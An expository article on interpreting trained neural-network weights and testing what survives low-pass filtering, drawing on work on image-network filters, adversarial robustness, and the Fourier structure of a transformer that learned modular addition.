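# Reading trained neural-network weights, and what survives when their high-frequency components are removed

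## What it means to read weights, and what "noise" and "high frequency" mean for them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a large set of numbers, its weights, than on instructions a programmer wrote. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in tables called matrices, which look like static when printed. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as a sample, and adds that even a specialist would struggle to work out from such numbers what the model does.

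Researchers ask whether anybody can read these tables, that is, work out from the numbers what the network does and how. They also ask how much of the tables can be smoothed, rounded off or disturbed before the network's abilities fail. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Numbers that look like noise may not be noise, and a filter like the ones that remove hiss from old recordings may not leave the useful part behind. A very small network is enough to show that the inference from how the numbers look to what can be removed fails in more than one place.

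### A network with twelve weights

Take a network with one input, x, four units in the middle and one output. Each middle unit multiplies x by a weight of 1, adds a constant (0, −1, −2 or −3), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output unit adds up the four results with outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3)

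For an input of 2.5, the middle units hold 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the output is 3.5. These intermediate values are called activations, and they change with the input, while the twelve weights (four incoming, four outgoing and the four constants, which count as weights here) stay fixed. The four middle units form a layer, and they are called hidden units because they are neither input nor output. The network acts as a soft switch whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 3 and stays there.

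If the right answer for the input 2.5 were 4, the squared error would be 0.25. That would be the loss, the measure of prediction error that training lowers. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 nats if that probability was 10% and zero if it was 100%.

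Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are deep stacks of layers. Each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. If the small network worked this way, it would pass on x + f(x), which is 6 for an input of 2.5. In a real model, this running total is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream.

We can read the twelve weights above only because we know what they connect. The −1 on the third hidden unit, for example, means something because we know that the unit measures how far x exceeds 2 and what the output stands for. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. Someone reverse engineering such a program has to invent names for its variables before the instructions make sense, and a weight likewise needs a label at both ends.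 The number of weights also makes a network hard to read. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights first, and they admit that they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the long tail of small ones.

### The dispute over "inscrutable matrices"

The best-known statement of despair about reading large models comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would be lethal. One of them, as worded in MIRI's later edition, *AGI Ruin*, is that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a layer directs its attention do not help determine whether the system was planning to kill people. Yudkowsky also claims that the thinking inside the matrices is probably alien, and that knowing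 a weak system has bad plans does not tell anyone how to build a strong one without them. These two claims would stand even if the matrices were legible.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had stated the pessimism more precisely in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. These weights may have no short description, since the visual world does not have one either. On this view, researchers should try to understand the architecture, learning rule, loss and data that produce the weights.

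1a3orn (2023) replied to Yudkowsky's phrase in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that every generally intelligent system anyone has seen consists of huge numbers of simple connected units, so an alternative built from legible parts may not exist. Among such systems, matrices that a computer multiplies in step are easier to study than neurons that fire at their own times. 1a3orn also attributes the difficulty to the subject matter, since any program that predicted all of human writing as well as GPT-4 does would have to encode most of what people write about, and would be hard to read whatever its parts were. The post compares Yudkowsky to an astronomer in 1600 who finds Tycho Brahe's tables inscrutable, when those tables were what let Kepler find his laws. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than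 Logic/Probability/Etc*, had already disputed the related belief that diagrams of cause and effect are inherently readable. His example is a small diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both wet a pavement, which looks very clear, though its clarity may come largely from the English words on its nodes.

Both sides, Lillicrap and Kording included, attribute the size of a trained network to the amount of detail in the world. But something large can still be orderly. An encyclopaedia has no short version either, and people read it one entry at a time. The question is whether trained weights can also be separated into parts that make sense on their own. The reply is too quick to attribute any difficulty in separating them to the subject matter. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap (superposition), and the difficulty comes partly from this way of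 storing them. Argument alone can't settle the question, which requires examining specific cases.

### Three meanings of "noise"

People who call weights noisy may mean that the numbers look random, that they can't be compressed, or that removing them would do no harm. These are separate properties, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

It is easy to show that weights look random. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on rounding weights, examined Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion weights. It compared the values in each matrix with the best-fitting bell curve (a Gaussian) and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The gap was below 1% in every layer for the value and output matrices of the attention layers, and for all the matrices of the feed-forward layers between them. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025)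 reports the same bell curves in large models more widely.

But whether weights look random depends on the test. A histogram ignores position, so sorting all the numbers in a matrix from smallest to largest would ruin the network without changing the histogram. The weights can therefore form a perfect bell curve however structured their arrangement is. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) used a better test on networks for recognising handwritten digits, based on statistics that combine entries from across the matrix and stay the same however the units are numbered. A simple Gaussian model fitted the freshly initialised matrices well but the trained ones poorly.

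An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a value that occurs with probability p. The average over all values, the Shannon entropy, is the fewest bits per value that a lossless code can achieve when the values are independent. Four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 need an average of 1.75 bits each, where a naive format uses 2. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) applies this to language models and argues that the usual storage formats leave redundancy behind. The signs of the weights are harder to compress. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) measures how far small patches of plus and minus signs depart from coin flips, which have an entropy of one bit per sign, and finds that the random signs a network starts with tend to persist through training. This is an obstacle to storing weights in less than one bit each. The signs still can't be discarded, because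 training has fitted everything else around them.

Calling data "noise" can mean that it looks random, that it can't be compressed, or that changing it has no effect, and data can have one of these properties without the others. The bytes of a zip file look random and can't be compressed much further, because a good compressor has removed every regularity it could find, but changing a single bit may spoil the contents. The digits of π also look random, yet a short program can print as many as you like. Some weights are noise in all three senses. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play small video games on a ten-by-ten board. They point out that training has no data to learn from on a square where nothing ever appears, so the weights leaving it keep their small random starting values. Setting those weights to zero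 would not change how the network plays, as long as that square stays empty.

In every claim about removal, "without harm" means without harm to the loss or the test score on a particular set of inputs. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) describes the weights of various models as Gaussian, but it also cites the finding that pruning only part of one kind of matrix completely destroys Llama-7B's ability to write text.

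### Waves in a list of numbers

The idea of filtering comes from sound and images, where it works well. Any list of numbers is a sum of waves. For four numbers the waves are a constant, (1, 1, 1, 1); two that go through one cycle over the length of the list, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1); and one that goes through two cycles, (1, −1, 1, −1), which is the fastest variation that four numbers can hold. (They look square because four points are too few to show the curve. A sine wave of suitable height and starting point passes exactly through them.) The list (9, 7, 3, 1), for instance, is

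5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 3 × (1, 1, −1, −1) + 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

and needs none of the remaining wave. The multipliers 5, 3 and 1 are the strengths of its frequency components. Nothing gets lost in the translation: four numbers become four strengths, and the strengths give back the four numbers.

A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and drops or shrinks the fast ones. Dropping the fastest wave here turns the list into (8, 8, 2, 2), which is coarser but still falls from left to right. Dropping the one-cycle waves as well leaves only the average, (5, 5, 5, 5). A table of numbers can be filtered the same way along its rows and columns, which blurs the image if the table is a photograph. Blurring does little damage to most photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, so the slow waves hold most of the picture and the fast ones hold fine detail and camera grain.

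All of this leans on the word "neighbouring". Frequency is a property of numbers in a certain order.

### Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

Swapping the small network's second and third hidden units, each with its constant and outgoing weight, puts the constants in the order 0, −2, −1, −3. The outgoing weights change from (1, 1, −1, −1), a pure slow wave, to (1, −1, 1, −1), the fastest wave four values can form. The output is still the same for every x, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

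A low-pass filter that removes the fastest wave leaves the original network unchanged. In the reordered network, which behaved identically before filtering, the same filter sets all four outgoing weights to zero, so the output is zero for every input.

The general rule is just as short. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it for a hidden layer in which unit j has incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weights a, with σ for the cut-off at zero or any similar function. For every reordering π,

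Σ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four units and about 10⁸⁹ for 64. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the counts for successive layers multiply. When the cut-off is at zero, the output also stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and constant are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, so the function does not determine the size of an individual weight.

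Training does not arrange hidden units in a tidy order. It starts from random values that treat all the units alike, and each job goes to whichever unit happens to lean towards it. Two 1s and two −1s have six arrangements, of which four are slow waves and two are the fastest wave, so the soft switch has a two-in-three chance of surviving a low-pass filter. Along hidden units, such a filter therefore removes content that depends on how the units are numbered, rather than separating coarse structure from fine.

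### Where an order does exist

Some rows and columns of a weight table do have neighbours, usually where they touch the outside world.

| What the positions stand for | Natural order? |
|---|---|
| Pixels inside a small image filter | Yes, left to right and top to bottom |
| Squares of a game board at the input | Yes, as on the board |
| Inputs that stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2, … | Yes, by size |
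| Channels of an image network (its parallel filters) | No |
| Hidden units of a language model | No |

In image networks, a single array of weights can have some axes whose order is arbitrary and others whose order matters. Voss and colleagues describe the weights between two image layers as an array with four axes: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains that the channels can be renumbered freely, provided the next layer is renumbered to match. But *Interfaces and Modules* stresses that shuffling the positions inside a filter produces a different filter.

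In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only the printed weights of a small network, could identify which video game the network played. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the right game 12 times out of 12, but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so their answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

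They came mostly from the input layer. Each input represents one kind of object on one square of the board and has 32 weights leading to the hidden units. Colouring each square by the overall size of its 32 weights reveals the paddle of Breakout or the maze of Pac-Man. The overall size of 32 numbers does not depend on their order, so the calculation removes the hidden-unit axis, which has no meaningful neighbours, while preserving the layout of the board. A person can read the resulting picture as well as a language model can.

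Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. Astra found the layout each time, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, but mostly missed the rules. It described the network as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the action for whacking a mole was to stand still. In all three attempts at a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it described the movement almost exactly but called the game Frogger and missed that the ship was firing. How the actions work depends on how hidden units combine, which a map of the board doesn't show.

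Other studies removed the spatial layout or changed the labels. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained Atari players on the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 still got 14 of 20 attempts right, with successes in three of the four games, but it could have relied on published lists of which byte holds which object's coordinates. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, renumbered the outputs of a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. In a single run, Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were the vehicles. However, it named them according to the dataset's usual numbering, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong.

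Size also limits how well weights can be read. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of small clinical prediction networks, Astra could read only up to about a thousand weights without tools. With a calculator, it did as well from the network's predictions alone as from its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to work out what output a network would give, and reached 99.0% accuracy on small transformers the model had not seen. However, this task amounts to running the network rather than explaining how it works. These results weaken the claim that weights are inscrutable but don't refute it. Weights connected directly to labelled, ordered inputs are fairly easy to interpret in part, but how far hidden layers can be interpreted is still disputed.

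For hidden layers, we need rankings that stay the same when the neurons are renumbered. Singular values, the strengths of the simple patterns that add up to a matrix, give one such ranking. For example, the outgoing weights of the small network have a single singular value, 2, in either order. Curvature, the rate at which the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction, gives another, because renumbering relabels the directions without changing the rates. Neither singular values nor curvatures are frequencies, although people sometimes call the low end of either ranking "noise".

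### Distributed representation

Even with a good ranking, single weights in a trained network rarely mean anything on their own, because the network uses a distributed representation. Each feature, a property of the input such as the presence of a cat, is spread over many units, and each unit takes part in many features. In a local code, each feature would have its own unit. For example, suppose a network has two units, and "cat" adds (1, 1) to their activations while "night" adds (1, −1). A cat by day gives (1, 1), a cat at night gives (2, 0), and half the sum of the two activations recovers "cat" exactly. Nothing is random or lost, but neither unit stands for either feature, and any weight leaving the first unit acts on both. The features correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of units, so they are hard to identify by reading one unit at a time. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet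 die Black Box*, a German press report on an experimental OpenAI model, says that in ordinary dense networks even simple concepts end up divided among neurons in different parts of the model.

Weights without such a code look different. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write a Breakout network number by number, without training, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave two language models a Breakout network that Astra had written in this way. Each model independently turned it back into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. By contrast, a network trained in the ordinary way used nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

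If a feature is spread evenly across a thousand units, deleting one unit removes a thousandth of that feature's signal and slightly weakens every other feature that passes through the unit. Small, scattered damage may therefore go unnoticed for a long time, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the damaged weights were doing nothing.

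## Image networks, whose filters can be looked at and smoothed

Image networks are the main case in which weights have natural neighbours. Many are convolutional, so their weights come in small square filters laid out like pixels, and a filter has spatial frequencies in the same sense as a photograph. Researchers can look at these filters, and can also smooth them and check what the network still recognises.

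### A filter as a small picture

A typical filter is three pixels wide and three high. The network lays it over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the nine products. It then moves the filter one pixel over and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The sums form a new image, called a channel, which is brightest where the filter's pattern occurs.

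A 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) detects vertical edges. The weighted sum of the pixels is zero on an evenly grey area, and 3 where black (0) on the left meets white (1) on the right. When the weights are printed as dark and light squares, they look like an edge, so anyone can see what the filter detects.

A filter with rows of (−1, 2, −1) gives zero where the image brightens gradually from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, while the edge filter gives 0.6. On stripes one pixel wide (0, 1, 0), this filter gives 6 and the edge filter gives zero. The faster a filter's weights vary, the finer the image detail it responds to. The rows of these two filters and the flat row (1, 1, 1) are three waves that can be combined to make any row of three weights. Using the same waves down the columns as well gives nine patterns for a 3 × 3 filter.

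All this applies directly to the first layer, whose filters act on the image's red, green and blue values. Researchers have printed these filters as pictures for years, and many of the pictures show edges or contrasts between colours.

### Reading the deeper layers

A filter in a deeper layer is a stack of small pictures, one for each channel it slides over. Earlier layers produce these channels, and there may be hundreds of them. A weight needs a label at both ends, so *Visualizing Weights* uses a computer-generated image for each unit that activates it strongly. Researchers can then print the weights between two units as a small picture, with the units' images on either side.

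Voss and colleagues studied a unit that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image network from Google. They took all the weights at one position in the unit's filter and generated an image for that combination of inputs. The upper positions produced windows and the lower ones wheels, so the unit detects a car as windows above wheels. If a position responds to several unrelated things, this method can't show them separately because it blends them into one image.

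Sometimes a few patterns account for a whole group of units. For example, six units that detect the border between a finely textured area and a smooth one mostly combine two groups of inputs, one for fine texture and one for its absence. Voss and colleagues also multiplied the weights of successive layers to find the overall effect of one unit on another in a later layer. The results often form smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals, and they don't know how to interpret these shapes. The multiplication can mislead for units that respond to a texture border in either direction, because the two cases cancel out and fine texture appears to have no effect.

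Some structure is visible across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of several common networks. When they trained the networks on images turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. The stripes therefore come from the images, where up and down matter more than left and right. They propose that the stripes preserve information about vertical position, which the network would otherwise lose in its final step of averaging over all positions. Removing that step eliminated the stripes in two of three standard networks.

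### Filtering the images

Researchers often study frequency in image networks by filtering the pictures rather than the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* to test whether networks depend on detail that people can't see. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, so it is a sum of 1,024 waves per colour. They split each picture into two, one made of the waves up to a chosen frequency r and the other made of the remaining waves.

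At r = 12, the low part holds about 440 of the waves and looks almost the same as the original, while a person can barely make out anything in the high part. In eight printed examples, the network classified the original and the high part correctly but got the low part wrong. Such cases are unusual, and Wang (2020) counts about 600 of them in a later summary under the same title. He thinks that nothing makes a network ignore information that helps predict the labels, not that networks favor high frequencies.

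Wang and colleagues also trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of each picture and tested them on whole pictures. Training on the lowest 50 or so waves (r = 4) gave 62% accuracy, and r = 16 gave 77%, compared with 86% after ordinary training. Training on the waves above r = 4 gave only 20%, and on those above r = 8 only 9%, where guessing would give 10%. The comparison is a little unfair to the high frequencies, because networks trained without broad areas of colour then had to classify ordinary pictures. Still, most of what carries over to new pictures seems to be in the low frequencies, which networks also learn first. After one pass through the data, the network classified about 40% of the r = 4 versions correctly, but when the labels were shuffled and it could only memorise, it did not learn the low frequencies first.

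Later studies disagree about how much classifiers rely on fine detail, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the task. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that middle or high frequencies were disproportionately important across several datasets and networks. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks get most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 from lower frequencies. They filtered the training and test pictures alike, so each network was tested on the kind of picture it had trained on, and removing high frequencies reduced accuracy only a little.

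Şirin and colleagues also found that, on pictures of fabrics, tissue samples and other textures, networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry information such as shading and camera effects, even though one would expect fine detail to matter most in these pictures. Removing these frequencies improved accuracy by up to 10%, so low frequencies aren't always the useful ones. Fine detail does matter for telling very similar categories apart. In an experiment in *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026), slight blurring helped a ResNet-18 on such a task, but heavy blurring made its accuracy collapse.

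Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for the smallest set of frequencies that a network needs to recognize each class in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They divided the spectrum into patches, tried random selections of 60% of them, and kept the selections on which the network did best. After six rounds with smaller and smaller patches, about 5% of the spectrum was left. The network could still classify some classes correctly from this remainder, which was mostly texture. Relying on texture is a shortcut that works on new photographs with the same textures but hinders the network on sketches and cartoons.

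Blurring can also make a network's mistakes more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for a large model, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14. Some images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The share of decisions that followed the shape rose from 60% to 96%, the same as for people. Accuracy on a broader set of distorted images fell from 78% to 72%, also the human level. The model had apparently identified some images correctly by using detail that people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, did not use.

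The sensitivity to fine detail comes partly from the network's design. Most image networks use ReLU, the same abrupt cut-off at zero as in the twelve-weight network above. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. Maps of these reactions look grainy for ReLU networks, but they were smoother when the same networks were trained with a rounded version of ReLU.

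### Filtering the weights

Smoothing a filter differs from blurring an image. The two are closely related only in the first layer, where a filter without high frequencies can't respond to high frequencies in the image. Wang and colleagues smoothed only that layer because, as they point out, the connection is unclear in deeper layers, whose filters act on channels.

Their aim was to protect the network against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to cause a wrong answer. A known defence is to include such images in training. Wang and colleagues noticed that networks trained in this way had smoother first-layer filters, and they tried to get the same protection by smoothing the filters of a finished network, without any retraining:

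new weight = old weight + ρ × (sum of its eight neighbours)

At the border of the filter, the smoothing formula repeats the outermost weights to supply the missing neighbours. With ρ = 1, it removes five of the nine patterns in a 3 × 3 filter, all those that contain the fast wave (−1, 2, −1). It multiplies the flat pattern by nine, the two edge patterns by six, and the pattern that varies slowly in both directions by four.

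The table shows the share of images that each network classified correctly. FGSM attacks change the image in one step, and PGD attacks change it in many small steps. The number after each attack's name is the largest change allowed to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
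| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images by more than 22 percentage points. Even ρ = 0.1, which weakens the fast patterns by only a tenth, lowered it by four points. Some of this loss may be due to the amplification, since the later layers had learned to work with weaker signals. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of weakening the fast patterns, but the results don't support the idea that the fast part of a filter is noise that can be removed without harm.

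The gain in protection was small. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the smoothed ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained one against changes of 0.09. This is true for PGD, where both did worse than guessing, but not for FGSM, where the smoothed network scored 12.7% against 13.7%. In his summary, Wang more cautiously reports "only marginal improvements". He adds that he also tried filtering the high frequencies out of trained filters directly and penalising differences between neighbouring weights during training, with no better results. Filtering the input images stopped most attacks, but it did so by hiding the gradients that attackers use to calculate their changes, and Wang doesn't regard this as a solution.

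Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, measured how the frequencies in the filters change during training, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it grew to only 2.4 times, and accuracy was higher (94.5% against 92.0%). Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. But the measure excludes low frequencies, so the result could also come from weight decay shrinking all frequencies equally. The more accurate network still ended up with more high-frequency energy than it had at the start.

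### Filters stored as waves

Filters can also be built from waves from the start, rather than smoothed after training. In *DCT-Conv*, Chęciński and Wawrzyński (2020) had networks learn the strengths of nine wave patterns for each 3 × 3 filter. A fixed formula, the discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG files), calculates the filter's weights from these strengths. Before training, they set a share of the strengths to zero and kept them there. They report that in one case a network could do without 99.9% of them.

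The test used ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The ordinary network reached 67.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 73.3% with 99% of the strengths switched off, 71.4% with 99.9% off, and 64.2% with 99.99% off. With all of them off, it was only 34.2%, so the network needed the few that had remained. A filter that covers 128 channels has 1,152 strengths, so switching off 99.9% leaves an average of about one per filter.

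But the figure applies only to the 3 × 3 filters, which held 11.3 million of the network's 23.7 million weights. Chęciński and Wawrzyński left alone the 12.1 million weights in 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at a single pixel, so more than half of all the weights remained. When they treated the 1 × 1 filters in a similar way, the limit was about 90%. The accuracy of VGG-16, which has almost only 3 × 3 filters, fell from 71.8% to 70.9% with 30% switched off and to 65.2% with 90% switched off. In two networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, switching off 90% more than doubled the error.

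The experiment also doesn't show that high frequencies are dispensable, because it removed slow and fast patterns alike, at random. It is unclear whether the waves helped at the extreme rates, since Chęciński and Wawrzyński did not switch off ordinary weights at the same rates for comparison. ResNet50 may have had far more 3 × 3 filters than it needed for such small pictures. It was also trained with the gaps already in place, so its remaining weights could adjust to compensate, unlike those of the network whose filters Wang and colleagues smoothed.

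## Networks that add numbers with waves

Numbers, like pixels, have a natural order. If a network has a separate list of weights for each input number, we can arrange the lists in order from 0 and compare the weights at the same position in each list. In networks that have learned to add, these weights often rise and fall in regular waves. Researchers have worked out how one small network uses its waves, including the formula its weights compute. Large language models contain similar waves, and the slow and fast ones have different functions.

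### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and had to infer the answers for the rest.

The main network has a single layer. An embedding table holds 128 weights for each of the 113 numbers. An attention step brings information about the two numbers together, and 512 hidden units process the result. The output weights then turn the activations of these units into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. (Researchers usually call these scores logits.)

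The network soon got every training pair right but failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list into waves, to the embedding table. They ran it along the 113 numbers rather than the 128 positions in each number's list, because the order of those positions is arbitrary. They then combined the 128 strengths at each frequency into one overall size, as with the maps of game boards above.

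A list of 113 values has 56 frequencies, from k = 1, which completes one cycle over the list, to k = 56. Only six were noticeably strong in the embedding table, and the later parts of the network used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies. The table contains 14,464 weights, but nearly all of them are mixtures, in different proportions, of the same twelve waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the six frequencies.

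### How waves can add

For a key frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding table turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle, like that of a clock hand. It does the same for b. The network then combines the two positions using a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

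This turns the hand by both angles. The remainder needs no extra step, because a hand that has gone all the way round is back where it started. To score a candidate answer c, the output weights use one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Each output stands for one fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be weights. At each key frequency, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from all its key frequencies.

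A smaller modulus shows why the network uses more than one frequency. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, and there are only three frequencies. Each frequency k gives candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7). Candidates equally far from the right answer around the circle get equal scores.

| Candidate c | Steps from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
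| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so an error of 0.2 in each score could put a wrong answer ahead. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

With a single frequency modulo 113, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Eight steps at frequency 14 turn the hand by 112/113 of a full circle, so a candidate eight steps from the right answer scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990, which rules it out. The candidate 16 steps away scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives it −0.65.

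A network doesn't need all 56 frequencies for this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

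m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead of 0.4. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with this design each used between three and five frequencies.

### Keeping and removing the key frequencies

Much of the evidence for this account comes directly from the weights. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the matrices between the hidden units and the scores into a single table and split it into waves along the 113 possible answers. When they rebuilt the table from the five key frequencies alone, it differed from the original by less than 0.55% of the table's overall size. The hidden units are also specialised. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The weights leaving the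 44 units that work at frequency 14 consist almost entirely of waves of that frequency.

The researchers also tested the account by ablation, which means removing parts of the calculation. They split the network's scores for all pairs of inputs into waves and kept only those at the five key frequencies. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, so the network did slightly better without the other 51 frequencies. The improvement has no practical value, since the network already gave the right answer a probability above 99.9999%, but it means the removed frequencies contributed nothing useful.

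Removing only the key frequencies instead raised the loss, from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11 in four networks trained from other random starting weights. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.7. The closest figure for the main network is a loss of 5.27, from a slightly different operation in which Nanda and colleagues edited the hidden units' activations to remove the ten directions that carry the key frequencies.

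These ablations change scores or activations, not the stored weights. For the hidden units, this makes little difference, because removing a direction from their activations has the same effect as removing it from the weights applied to them.

Filtering makes more of a difference earlier in training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network has memorised the training pairs but still fails on new ones, while the waves gradually build up in its weights. Keeping only the key frequencies during this phase improves its answers on new pairs. What the network has memorised is probably spread over all the frequencies and masks the waves. Weight decay removes the memorised part between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Here a filter does remove harmful noise from a network, but it needs a list of the frequencies to keep, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network.

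*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case in simpler networks without attention, some of which had trained on so many wrong answers that they could not generalise. Even in these, the input weights formed waves whose phases (starting points) mostly fitted together as addition requires. Idealised networks built from these phases reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. Part of this improvement comes from the researchers, who already knew what form the solution should take and supplied it. Even so, the weights contained useful structure that the original networks' accuracy did not reveal.

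### Why "high" has no fixed meaning here

In the table for modulo 7, the columns for the three frequencies contain the same scores in a different order because we can rename the numbers without changing the task. Suppose we double every number modulo 7, so that 5 becomes 3, 4 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4. The sum 5 + 4 = 2 turns into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also correct, as is every other renamed sum. But a wave that had frequency 2 now has frequency 1, frequency 1 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 2.

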